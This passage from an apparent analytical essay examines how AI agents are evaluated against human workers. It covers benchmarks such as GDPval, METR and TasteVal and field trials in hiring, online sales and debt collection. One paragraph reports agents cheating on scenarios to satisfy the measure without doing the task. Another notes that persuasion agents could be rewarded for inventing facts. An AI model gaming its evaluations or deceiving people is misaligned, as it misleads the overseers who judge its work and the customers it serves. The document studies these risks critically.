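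Some later GDPval figures compare models only with each other, not with people. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, ran GDPval tasks on newer models and counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

Even this blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name. Experts agreed with one another on 71 per cent of comparisons. When Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts look at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, about 23 per cent of the new ratings put the model's work ahead. Some disagreement is natural when the work has no single right answer, but it means a lead of a few points depends partly on who the judges were.

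The two tests gave very different results for GPT-5, which had a win rate of 39 per cent on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, while many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index involve 3D scenes, long videos or working games. The scales also differ. On GDPval, two equally good professionals would each win half of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, so parity is at 50 per cent or somewhat higher. The Remote Labor Index has no known figure for parity. A manager who saw only one of these results could easily misjudge how well the model would do a third kind of work, such as handling billing disputes.

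### Human time as the measure

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, doesn't compare finished work at all. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then recorded which of those tasks each model could complete. For each model they fitted a curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

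Here t is the time people need for a task, b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model will succeed on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty by how long people take, and the model may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

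The result therefore depends on t, and so on the people METR timed. They were mostly skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience, whom METR hired to do tasks they hadn't seen before. METR generally took the geometric mean of the successful attempts and left out the failures. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours and two others give up, the geometric mean of the successes is two hours. If the two who gave up would have needed sixteen hours each, the geometric mean for all five would be about 4.6 hours. Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and so understates the horizon of a model that can do them.

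Unfamiliarity pushes the other way. When METR gave contractors problems from its own code repository, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes an outsider two hours might then take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. A model with a two-hour horizon would look like a substitute for two hours of a new contractor's time, but for well under half an hour of an experienced colleague's. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel. A software company with long-serving staff should time those staff on its own code before it uses a horizon to plan their work. (METR's experiments with developers address a separate question, which is whether AI help makes people faster.)

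### The best expert or a typical one

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. Each of its eight tasks sets an open-ended goal, such as getting the best result from a small language model. The researcher, who may be a person or a model, describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same for every researcher, runs the experiment and reports the results without being told whether a person or a model wrote the description. The researcher then plans the next experiment, and continues until the attempt has used 40 hours on a single data-centre chip. Because the coding agent does all the programming, a model can't score higher just by being a better programmer.

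The main score is a compute multiplier:

Compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach it

A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, scored 2.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It reached expert level quickly but did not get very far beyond it. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's scores 1, its final results averaged 1.14.

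"The expert" here is the best human attempt on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people but spread them over eight tasks, so the expert score is on average the best of three attempts. If all the experts on a task come from the same pool, the best of k attempts falls on average k/(k + 1) of the way up that pool. For three attempts this is the 75th percentile, which means a fourth expert would beat the best of the three only one time in four. For 24 attempts it would be the 96th percentile. The model's score, by contrast, is an average over six attempts per task. Opus 5.5 therefore beat a score that most of the experts would not reach, and its lead over a typical expert should be larger than 2.3.

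ARC Prize chose a lower bar for the game-like environments, the median person. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels, but this figure doesn't show how many people used fewer actions than the model.

The conditions in TasteVal favoured the experts in some ways and hindered them in others. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand, but didn't let them use AI to plan or interpret experiments. The experts also had to learn to write descriptions for a coding agent that doesn't fill in gaps. An automatic monitor rejected about 5.6 of their descriptions per attempt, mostly for missing details, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Rejections used no computing time and became much rarer as the experts got used to the system. The average attempt cost $9,123 for a human, including salary, and $282 for Opus 5.5. For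 the cost of one human attempt, the laboratory could run the model about 32 times and keep the best result.

### Champions, canvassers and real donations

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders at several levels of skill. Participants rated a British policy proposal, held a text conversation with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. Software randomly assigned each participant to an AI or a human without telling them which. The table gives the AI's lead over each group of humans in percentage points of agreement.

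| Human persuaders | AI's lead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, among them four world champions | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The AI's lead over ordinary online workers, the usual comparison group in earlier research, was twice as large as its lead over the coached debaters.

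The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. So the AI's lead came from fitting in many more claims, not from making a better case in fifty words. A company running a text chat would have no reason to slow its agent down. On the telephone, speech limits how much anyone can get across in a minute, so the AI might lose much of its lead, though Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test speech.

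They also measured donations. Eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After talking with one of them or with the AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The donors were survey volunteers, and the real money they could give was a small windfall from the researchers. The canvassers, who usually work in person, had to type their messages and could not paste in prepared text. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. A charity that depends on monthly donors would need a test with larger sums and a longer commitment before replacing its canvassers.

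### What carries over to deployment

The broadband company can run its test on the 200 disputes before any customer deals with the agent. If the agent promises refunds that don't exist, the company finds out and loses only some staff time. It can also rerun the same disputes when the vendor updates the model, or after changing a single instruction to see the effect, which it couldn't do with last month's live callers. Patwardhan and colleagues tested an instruction this way and found that telling GPT-5 to check its files carefully raised its win rate by about 5 percentage points. Jaffe and Sherburn don't release their tasks, and Mazeika and colleagues publish only ten of their 240 projects, to keep the tests out of models' training data.

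An agent that scores well may still do worse on the job, because the test differs from the job in several ways. The largest difference may be **missing context**. Whoever writes a complete brief has already done part of the work, by finding out what the customer wants and which documents matter. Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42 per cent of the original length on average, and GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what it needed. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of their tasks, so that models had to devise their own measure of progress, and the compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts never tried the harder version, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model would compare with them. Experienced staff deal with half-explained problems every day, and a test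 with complete briefs doesn't measure that skill.

A win rate also leaves out **the cost of checking**. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what happens if a professional asks the model first, reviews its answer and redoes the task when the answer isn't good enough:

Expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to do a task, while a professional took 109 minutes to review its work and 404 minutes to do the task alone. GPT-5's work was good enough on 39 per cent of tasks. If the professional redoes the rest, a task takes about 360 minutes on average. This is 1.12 times as fast as the professional working alone, even though the model alone is 90 times as fast. With these times, asking the model first saves time only if its work is good enough on more than about 28 per cent of tasks, which is the combined time for the model's attempt and the review, divided by the professional's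 time to do the task alone. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5 per cent, would have slowed the professional down.

Conversations are harder to test offline than documents, because the customer's next remark depends on what the agent just said. Developers often use **simulated customers**, which are other AI models playing the part. On SalesLLM, a benchmark for sales conversations, scores under two different simulators correlate at only r = 0.24, so scores under one account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores under the other. An agent that does well with one simulator may do poorly with another, and neither result is very reliable until someone checks it against real customers. The broadband company could do this cheaply by having its staff handle calls from a simulator playing past callers whose real conversations are on file. If staff resolve far more of the simulated calls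 than the real ones, the simulator makes the calls too easy.

Tests also have **no live consequences**. Judges in the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, whereas a client might discover months later that a part designed in 3D can't be manufactured. Win rates also count every loss equally. When GPT-5 lost on GDPval, experts most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's, but they called about 3 per cent of the losses catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer and giving the wrong diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's time and cost estimates leave out the cost of such mistakes.

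Finally, an agent can **satisfy the measure without doing the task**. The security startup Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. If nobody checks for cheating, a model that cheats about as often as Gemini did could outscore honest professionals. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor read every attempt, then checked each flagged case by hand and threw out the confirmed ones. They found no cheating in the final submissions of the experts or the strongest models, and attributed the low rates of cheating partly to careful task design. Their auditor ran on Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, and any cheating it missed would have stayed in the results.

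The same problem is harder to spot in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people changed their minds, and that false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. A charity that judged its agent by donations alone would reward it for inventing facts about children. In the broadband company's test, judges might prefer a warm reply saying that the disputed charge is gone. Before counting that reply as a win, someone should check the test account to see whether the agent removed the charge, and also check whether it was allowed to.

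## Field experiments that assign people to an AI or a human

Field experiments use real customers or applicants, so nobody has to write a brief or simulate a caller, and the people involved have something to gain or lose. Random assignment makes the AI and human arms alike at the start, but researchers lose this advantage if the arms differ in more than who does the work, or if they compare only some of the people they assigned. A trial of job interviews had the first problem, and a trial of online sales had the second.

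### An AI voice agent as job interviewer

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. PSG received 70,884 applications between 7 March and 7 June 2025 and found 67,056 of them eligible for an interview. A computer assigned 40,103 of these to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, in proportions set by PSG. The remaining 13,396 applicants could choose their interviewer, so they can't be included in a randomised comparison.

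The agent spoke to applicants by phone. It introduced itself as an AI and told them that a human would make the hiring decision. It followed the recruiters' interview guide, which has up to 14 topics, from the commute to salary expectations, and it could ask follow-up questions. Applicants who completed an interview in either arm took the same half-hour test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer. The experiment therefore tests the AI only as an interviewer, and it compares the AI with human interviewers. *Better Together* (2025), a hiring experiment with almost 37,000 applicants, can't make that comparison because its baseline was résumé screening.

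| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 1,179 (8.70%) | 3,904 (9.73%) | 12% |
| Started the job | 763 (5.63%) | 2,653 (6.62%) | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 626 (4.62%) | 2,172 (5.42%) | 17% |

The percentages are shares of everyone assigned to each arm, so this is an intention-to-treat comparison. For every 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more job starts and eight more people in work a month later. In a revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report the same 12 per cent gain in offers and again find more job starts and higher retention.

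Applicants interviewed by the AI were more likely to be in the job a month later because they were more likely to start work. Of the people who started, 82 per cent were still there after a month in both arms (626 of 763, and 2,172 of 2,653). According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's own business school, candidates whom the AI interviewed are more likely to receive offers and "stay at their jobs". The claim about staying is correct only if one counts all applicants, including those who never started.

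The gain in offers is 1.04 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.6. This interval is calculated as if the applications were nearly independent, but a core group of 43 recruiters handled 90 per cent of them, so one strict or generous recruiter can affect many results. When Jabarian and Henkel allow for this and adjust for the applicants' characteristics, the interval widens to roughly 0.3 to 1.7 points. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation, but the true gain could be quite small.

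After the trial, the researchers asked 173 of PSG's recruiters to predict its results. On offers, 36 per cent predicted a lower rate for the AI's applicants, 49 per cent predicted no difference and 15 per cent predicted a higher rate. On how long people with offers would stay employed, 48 per cent predicted a shorter time for the AI's applicants, 39 per cent predicted no difference and 13 per cent predicted a longer time. On both measures, most recruiters who expected a difference expected the opposite of what happened. Those who predicted equal retention were arguably right, since people who started work stayed equally often in both arms. A poll of its recruiters alone would have given PSG little reason to try the agent.

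### What else differed between the arms

Both arms used the same interview guide, the same test and the same pool of recruiters to make the decisions. In the human arm, the recruiter who held an interview also judged it. In the AI arm, the AI held the interview and a recruiter, who knew this, judged it. The arms therefore differed both in who asked the questions and in whether the person deciding had taken part in the conversation.

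The second change could matter a lot. A recruiter who is both interviewer and judge can stop as soon as an applicant seems unsuitable. In the transcripts, human interviewers ended about a quarter of their interviews because the applicant had failed some requirement, while the AI did so in about 7 per cent. Some of those applicants would have had no chance anyway, for example because they lived too far away. Others might have received an offer if the interview had continued. If so, PSG could have obtained part of the gain without AI by telling its recruiters to finish every interview.

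At PSG's walk-in centres, recruiters rated 28 per cent of their own interviews "poor" and 15 per cent of the AI's, while the share they rated "good" was about the same. The AI may have drawn better answers out of weak applicants, or recruiters may be kinder to a recording than to someone they have just spent 15 minutes interviewing. When the AI had done the interview, recruiters also relied less on their marks and more on the English test. A mark one standard deviation higher went with a 9.1-percentage-point higher chance of an offer for their own interviews, compared with 4.4 points for the AI's.

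A third arm, in which one recruiter conducts the interview and another judges it, would have separated the effects of the two changes. Suppose 9.4 per cent of applicants in that arm had received offers (an invented figure). Then 0.7 points of the gain would have come from splitting interviewing from judging, and only 0.3 from the AI. This breakdown matters to a firm whose interviewers and assessors are already different people, because it can gain only the part that comes from the AI. PSG can decide whether to keep its new system without the breakdown, since it adopts both changes together.

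Lower standards among recruiters are unlikely to explain all of the extra offers in the AI arm. If recruiters had lowered their standards, we would expect the extra offers to go to people less able or willing to take the job. But 68 per cent of the AI arm's offers led to a job start, compared with 65 per cent in the human arm, and in the revision Jabarian and Henkel find no decline in the productivity of the workers hired. Recruiters also had little reason to favour the agent, as only 12 per cent of them thought AI would do them more good than harm. This evidence doesn't rule out leniency, because offers were made after random assignment, so the people who received them may differ between the two arms.

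Jabarian and Henkel's explanation is that the AI collects more useful information. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five in the human interviews. In the revision, they argue that human interviewers' differing habits add noise to what the firm learns about applicants, and that the AI reduces this noise while still adapting to the person. This mechanism is plausible, but the transcripts are weak support for it. The sample sizes in the regressions imply that transcripts were available for about 68 per cent of the AI arm and only 14 per cent of the human arm. If the transcribed human interviews were shorter or worse than the other human interviews, the AI's lead on topics would partly reflect which interviews were transcribed.

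Applicants in the AI arm scored slightly lower in English, 3.15 out of 6 compared with 3.24, probably because the people who reached the test in the human arm were a more select group. Applicants took the test only after completing the interview, and human interviewers had by then turned more people away. The random draw made the arms alike at the start, so the lower score is not good evidence that the AI arm was given weaker applicants and that recruiters hired them anyway.

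Other differences come with deploying such an agent. About a quarter of the applicants had walked into a recruitment centre, where recruiters interviewed them face to face and the AI interviewed them by phone. The AI could also call at any hour. Among people who applied remotely and went on to start a job, the median wait for an interview was 0.32 days with the AI and 0.51 days with a human. Recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide after an AI interview and 2.6 days after one of their own, so the whole process from application to first day at work took 22 days with the AI and 19 with a human.

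The savings are uncertain too. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 at Philippine wages, and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03 depending on the supplier, after a set-up cost of $10,000. At a middle price of $2.06, PSG would save 42 cents per interview and recover the set-up cost after about 23,800 interviews. At the highest price, it would never recover that cost, because each AI interview would cost more than a human one. These estimates exclude the time recruiters spend reviewing interviews, which could be longer for interviews they didn't conduct.

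Jabarian and Henkel registered the trial the day before it began. Their plan, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), lists offers, job starts and retention among the outcomes to compare, so they chose these before seeing the data. They also committed to studying everyone invited to an interview. They expected about 27,000 applications and got more than twice as many. The paper states which analyses fell outside the plan, including all those that use the test scores.

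The paper also discloses that on 1 August 2025, after the study was complete, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post as Chief AI Economist at PSG, along with a renewed five-year research partnership. PSG had supplied the data but had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish. The conflict of interest is mild because the post is unpaid and came after the study, and anyone can recompute the main results from the raw counts. But future access to PSG's data is valuable to a researcher, and a replication with an unconnected firm would be more useful than another analysis of this trial.

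The results come from entry-level jobs that the firm wants to fill quickly through short, structured interviews. They provide little evidence about two-hour interviews for senior engineers.

### People who leave after the draw

Some applicants in the AI arm never had a proper interview. In the transcripts, 5 per cent of the AI's conversations ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent broke down in 7 per cent. Jabarian and Henkel still counted these applicants. A vendor might be tempted to drop them, arguing that the AI can't show its skill when an applicant ends the call.

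A hypothetical trial with 1,000 people in each arm shows how much this would matter. The human arm ends with 87 offers and the AI arm with 97, and 120 people leave the AI arm without an offer.

| Who counts in the AI arm | Offer rate, human arm | Offer rate, AI arm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 assigned | 87/1,000 = 8.7% | 97/1,000 = 9.7% | 11% |
| The 880 who completed | 87/1,000 = 8.7% | 97/880 = 11.0% | 27% |

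The firm makes ten extra offers either way, and the larger figure comes only from dividing by fewer people. Counting only completers can also turn a loss into a gain. If the AI arm had produced 80 offers, it would be 8 per cent worse than the human arm with everyone counted, but 4 per cent better with only completers counted.

The 27 per cent gain is the AI's effect on the people who stay with it only if the 120 leavers were typical applicants, who would have received offers from a human at the usual rate of 8.7 per cent. If none of the leavers would have received an offer from anyone, then all 87 offers in the human arm went to applicants who would have stayed with the AI. The AI's effect on such applicants is then 97 offers against 87, a gain of 11 per cent. If the leavers were instead strong applicants with other options, and a human would have made offers to 24 of them, the comparison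 for the rest is 97 against 63, a gain of 54 per cent. The data are consistent with all three cases, because nobody observed how the leavers would have done with a human interviewer.

Excluding people who quit early from both arms wouldn't solve this. People quit with an AI for different reasons than they quit with a human, so the two groups who finish would still differ.

### An AI sales agent against live-chat staff

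In the sales trial, Tannenbaum tested an AI agent called Javo on 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites between May and September 2026. His company had trained Javo on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Most visitors in each arm never spoke to anyone. Among all the visitors assigned, including these, revenue per visitor was 10.0 per cent higher with Javo than with no agent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9), and the share who bought something, booked or became a serious lead was 8.0 per cent higher.

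The comparison with people comes from 20 hotels, holiday-rental firms, furniture shops and beauty brands that already had staff answering chats. Their 59 employees, with a median of 25 months in the job, kept their usual hours, scripts and incentives. Tannenbaum counted only visitors who first arrived while staff were on duty. This restriction doesn't bias the comparison, because a visitor's arrival time doesn't depend on the arm the software assigns, but it excludes any benefit from Javo working at night.

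Among visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26 per cent went on to buy, book or become a lead, compared with 11.20 per cent of those who chatted with staff. Satisfaction was 4.42 out of 5 for Javo and 4.43 for staff. A conversation with Javo cost $0.06, about a fiftieth of the $3.40 for one with an employee.

The two chat windows may have attracted different kinds of people, which would make the groups harder to compare. Javo had a chat button on every page and, on product pages, greeted visitors after 25 seconds. Visitors assigned to staff saw the site's ordinary chat window, which showed an employee's first name.

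In a hypothetical experiment, each arm has 10,000 visitors. In the staff arm, 500 keen shoppers open the chat and 56 of them buy, which is 11.2 per cent. In the AI arm, 500 equally keen shoppers chat, and the greeting draws in 300 others. Of these 800, 90 buy, or 11.25 per cent, so the AI and the staff appear equal. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Purchases by the 300 extra chatters | Purchases by the 500 keen shoppers | AI's rate with keen shoppers | Staff's rate with keen shoppers |
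|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extras are idle browsers | 15 | 75 | 15% | 11.2% |
| Extras were about to buy anyway | 60 | 30 | 6% | 11.2% |

The published percentages would be the same in both cases, even though the AI is a much better seller than the human in the first and a much worse one in the second.

The same trial contains a comparison that avoids this problem. A third group of visitors got an agent running on a general-purpose model, GPT-5.2, in the same chat window as Javo. Visitors typed their first message before either model had written anything specific to them, so the choice of model couldn't affect who chatted. Almost equal proportions did, 8.07 and 8.06 per cent. It is therefore fair to compare only the chatters, and among them Javo's conversion rate was 21.6 per cent higher than the GPT-5.2 agent's. In the staff arm, 5.80 per cent of visitors chatted. That figure covers 20 sites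 and Javo's covers all 100, so the mix of sites may explain part of the gap, but the figures don't show that the staff and Javo windows attracted the same people.

### Bounding the damage

Tannenbaum recognised the problem at the design stage and planned to address it by reporting the intention-to-treat difference between Javo and the staff and by computing **trimming bounds**, the economist David Lee's method for calculating how far the selection of chatters could have distorted the result. The results text includes neither the intention-to-treat difference nor the bounds.

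Trimming bounds assume that anyone who would chat in the less popular window would also chat in the more popular one. The more popular arm then contains the same kind of people as the other arm, plus a surplus. Nobody knows which chatters are the surplus, so the analyst estimates the effect twice, removing that number of people from the more popular arm first in the way least favorable to the AI and then in the way most favorable to it.

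The published rates can illustrate the method, if one supposes that Javo's chat rate on the 20 staffed sites was the same as on all 100. Out of 10,000 visitors per arm:

- 807 chat with Javo and about 91 of them buy.
- 580 chat with staff and about 65 of them buy.
- Javo therefore has a surplus of 227 chatters.

In the worst case for Javo, all 91 buyers belong to the surplus, and it sold nothing to the 580 people who are comparable with the staff's customers. In the best case, the surplus contains no buyers, and Javo's rate with the comparable people is 91/580, or 15.7 per cent, which is 40 per cent above the staff's rate. The bounds therefore don't show whether Javo did better or worse than the staff.

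The trimming bounds are this wide because few chatters buy, so a modest surplus of chatters in one group could include all the buyers. Even a tiny surplus matters. If 588 people had chatted with Javo and 580 with staff, all eight extra people would be buyers in the worst case. Javo's purchase rate among the other 580 would then be 10.0 per cent, more than a tenth below the staff's 11.2 per cent. Evaluators can seldom repair this kind of comparison afterwards with trimming bounds, but computing them shows how little the comparison has established.

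The intention-to-treat difference needs no assumption about who chats. Tannenbaum would only have had to count all purchases in each arm during staffed hours and divide by all the visitors assigned. The drawback, as he notes, is that visitors who don't chat dilute the effect. If 6 per cent of visitors chat and 11 per cent of those buy, chatters who buy make up 0.66 per cent of all visitors. The trial's planners assumed that 2.2 per cent of all visitors would buy, so chatters would account for about 30 per cent of purchases. If the AI sold a tenth less to them than staff do, total purchases would fall by only 3 per cent. A change that small is hard to detect, but a shop owner who pays the staff's wages would want to know whether total purchases went up or down.

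The broadband company could prevent this problem by showing every customer the same chat button and greeting, and randomly choosing who answers only after the customer has sent a first message. The two groups of chatters would then be alike, and the company could compare them without dilution. The agent would have to identify itself in its first reply, and the company would still count customers who left at that point in the agent's group.

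### The margin and the missing registration

Tannenbaum concludes that Javo is "non-inferior" to staff. In the design, he sets the margin at 10 per cent of the staff's rate of 11.2 per cent, so Javo's rate could be as low as about 10.1 per cent and still pass. He argues that a site would accept a modest loss of sales from a much cheaper agent, but not more than a tenth. In the abstract and the results, however, the margin is 7 per cent. The paper's appendix on deviations from the plan doesn't mention the change.

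Javo's estimated rate is 0.5 per cent above the staff's, with an interval from 5.0 per cent below to 6.0 per cent above. The lower end is within both margins, so the conclusion is the same with either. The stricter margin makes the result look more impressive, but because the paper contains two, readers can't tell which one came before the data. The interval also reflects only chance variation among the chatters. It doesn't account for the possibility that the two windows attracted different people, which could easily be a larger source of error.

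A public registration would settle the question about the margin. The appendix is titled "Deviations from the Registered Plan", but Tannenbaum states elsewhere that he claims no study registration, independent statistical review or external ethics approval. He is also the founder and chief executive of the company that sells Javo, and many of the 100 sites came from his network of clients and agencies. None of this shows that the numbers are wrong, but readers have to take his word for choices that Jabarian and Henkel's readers can check against a dated plan. The finding on Javo and GPT-5.2 has the sounder design but the same weakness.

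### Shared staff and shared stock

Both trials ran their arms side by side in the same organisations, so one arm could affect the other's results through spillovers. This risk was fairly low for hiring at PSG, because recruiters decided whether each applicant was good enough and client companies had a steady supply of vacancies. An offer to someone in the AI arm therefore seldom took a job from someone in the human arm. In a firm with ten vacancies and a thousand applicants, applicants in the arm with the better interviewer would take offers from those in the other arm, and the gap between the arms would overstate what the firm would gain by using that interviewer for everyone.

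Hotels and holiday rentals have this problem, and they made up 12 of the 20 sites with staffed chat. If Javo sells the last room on a Saturday, a visitor in the staff arm can't book it. The AI arm gains a booking and the staff arm loses one, but the hotel fills the same number of rooms. Tannenbaum planned to repeat the analysis without the dates on which sites sold out, and he accepts that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

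The staff's workload may also have changed, as in the broadband company's shared queue. During the trial, only 30 per cent of visitors to the staffed sites saw the human chat, while the employees kept their normal hours. They might sell less if they had to serve every visitor.

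## Experiments that follow later outcomes and human colleagues

The hiring trial followed applicants through their first month at work, and Tannenbaum subtracted refunds and cancellations made up to 30 days after his sales trial ended. Some effects of an AI agent take longer to appear, and others fall on the staff who work beside it. Two large experiments in China measured such effects, one at an online lender and the other in Alibaba's customer service.

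### A year of debt collection

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a lender that phones borrowers who miss a monthly payment. The data cover more than 22 million late payments from April 2021 to late 2022, each followed for at least a year. Some callers were people and others were software with an obviously synthetic voice. The software asked the borrower to pay within two hours, sorted the reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script. Voice agents built on language models are far more flexible, so the size of the gap the study found between human and software callers is out of date, but its designs would work just as well for newer agents.

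For each debt, they added up what the borrower had paid towards the missed payment, discounting later amounts at 24 per cent a year, and divided the total by the amount overdue on day 2, when the calls began.

One of their two comparisons relies on a rule. The lender left nearly all debts with a remaining principal of 300 yuan (about $42) or less with AI callers permanently, while human callers took over every larger debt by day 6 at the latest. This allows a **regression discontinuity** analysis, which compares cases just either side of a cut-off. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so if repayment jumps at exactly 300, the likely cause is the rule. Choi and colleagues fitted one line to the smaller debts and another to the larger ones, and measured the distance between the lines at the cut-off:

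Effect = (repayment at 300 yuan on the line for smaller debts) − (repayment at 300 yuan on the line for larger debts)

The method fails if borrowers can choose which side of the cut-off their debt falls on, or if something else that affects the outcome changes at 300 yuan. The lender never published its rule, and borrowers' ages, education and credit scores didn't jump at the cut-off. Debts did bunch at 300 yuan, with 2,042 in the half-yuan up to 300 and 1,317 in the half-yuan above it, but they also bunched at 200 and 400. Leaving out every debt within 2 yuan of the cut-off barely changed the results. The method only measures the effect for debts of around 300 yuan, and about 95 per cent of the lender's late debts were larger.

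The other comparison is a randomised trial of 147,424 larger debts. Each month the lender took a random tenth of the borrowers who were late for the second time and randomly split them in half. AI callers handled one half from day 2 to day 5, and human callers took over on day 6. Human callers handled the other half throughout.

The table gives the percentage of the overdue amount that the lender had collected by each date. (Some gaps differ by 0.1 from a simple subtraction because of rounding.)

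| Day | AI permanently | Just above the cut-off | Gap | AI until day 5, then humans | Humans throughout | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8 | 20.6 | −3.8 | 18.0 | 26.8 | −8.8 |
| 5 | 41.8 | 46.8 | −5.0 | 38.9 | 51.0 | −12.1 |
| 10 | 58.1 | 65.8 | −7.8 | 61.2 | 63.5 | −2.3 |
| 30 | 73.3 | 82.4 | −9.2 | 73.4 | 74.1 | −0.8 |
| 90 | 80.0 | 86.4 | −6.5 | 78.3 | 79.0 | −0.7 |
| 360 | 82.8 | 87.5 | −4.6 | 80.2 | 80.9 | −0.7 |

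When AI calling was permanent, the gap grew for a month and then shrank, partly because human callers made fewer calls while the AI kept calling almost twice a day for the rest of the year. In the randomised trial, most of the gap disappeared within days of human callers taking over, but a small part never did.

The result therefore depends on when the outcome is measured. If the lender had set a non-inferiority margin of 5 points, permanent AI calling would have passed on day 2 (95 per cent confidence interval −4.4 to −2.8) and failed clearly on day 30. After a year it would have failed narrowly, because the interval extends to −5.2, although the best estimate is inside the margin. Starting with AI and switching to humans would have failed on day 5 and passed on day 10. A manager who stopped the randomised trial after five days would probably have scrapped this second arrangement, which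 cost the lender only about 10 yuan ($1.50) per debt in the long run.

Subtracting callers' wages narrowed the gap further. After a year, the difference was no longer statistically significant when Choi and colleagues weighted every debt equally, and was 0.39 points when they gave larger debts more weight. This calculation omits the cost of recruiting and managing over 2,000 callers, which would favour the AI if included. It also omits software development costs and any effect on later payments, which would favour the humans.

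The early rows of the cut-off comparison need care, because all the debts just below 300 yuan and about 80 per cent of those just above it started with AI callers. If the 20 per cent with human callers produced the whole 3.8-point jump on day 2, humans must have collected 19 points more than the AI on those debts, over twice the gap in the randomised trial. Humans may do unusually well on the small debts that the lender picked for them, or something else about the calling may have changed at 300 yuan.

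### Later payments

Borrowers who had started with the AI were also more likely to miss later payments. In the randomised trial, 62.7 per cent of them missed the next payment, compared with 60.4 per cent of those whom only humans had called, and the gap was still 1.3 percentage points at the twelfth payment. Choi and colleagues interpret this as lasting damage to the lender's relationship with its borrowers.

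But the lender kept borrowers in the same group when they fell behind again, so those in the AI group usually got the AI again. Only the 2.3-point difference on the next payment can be attributed to the original few days of AI calls, because most borrowers missed that payment and the later differences also include the effect of repeated AI calls. Anyone who follows customers for a year has to report whether the treatment continued.

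Choi and colleagues also checked whether any weak first call does lasting harm. By the end of day 2, borrowers first called on a weekend had paid 1.5 points less, and those first called by a recent hire had paid about 1 point less, but both groups caught up within days. Choi and colleagues take this to suggest that AI contact is uniquely damaging, though they concede that an equally ineffective human might do the same harm.

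They give that concession too little weight. The gap that remained after a year was about 6 per cent of the gap on day 5. If a weekend call did lasting harm in the same proportion, borrowers would have paid about 0.1 points less after a year. The estimates are uncertain by several tenths of a point, so the check was too imprecise to detect harm of that size.

### Why the AI collected less

On day 2, human callers rang each borrower 6.1 times on average, while the AI rang each borrower 4.8 times. This difference matters when asking whether people respond worse to a machine, but not to a lender that would use the software as it stands.

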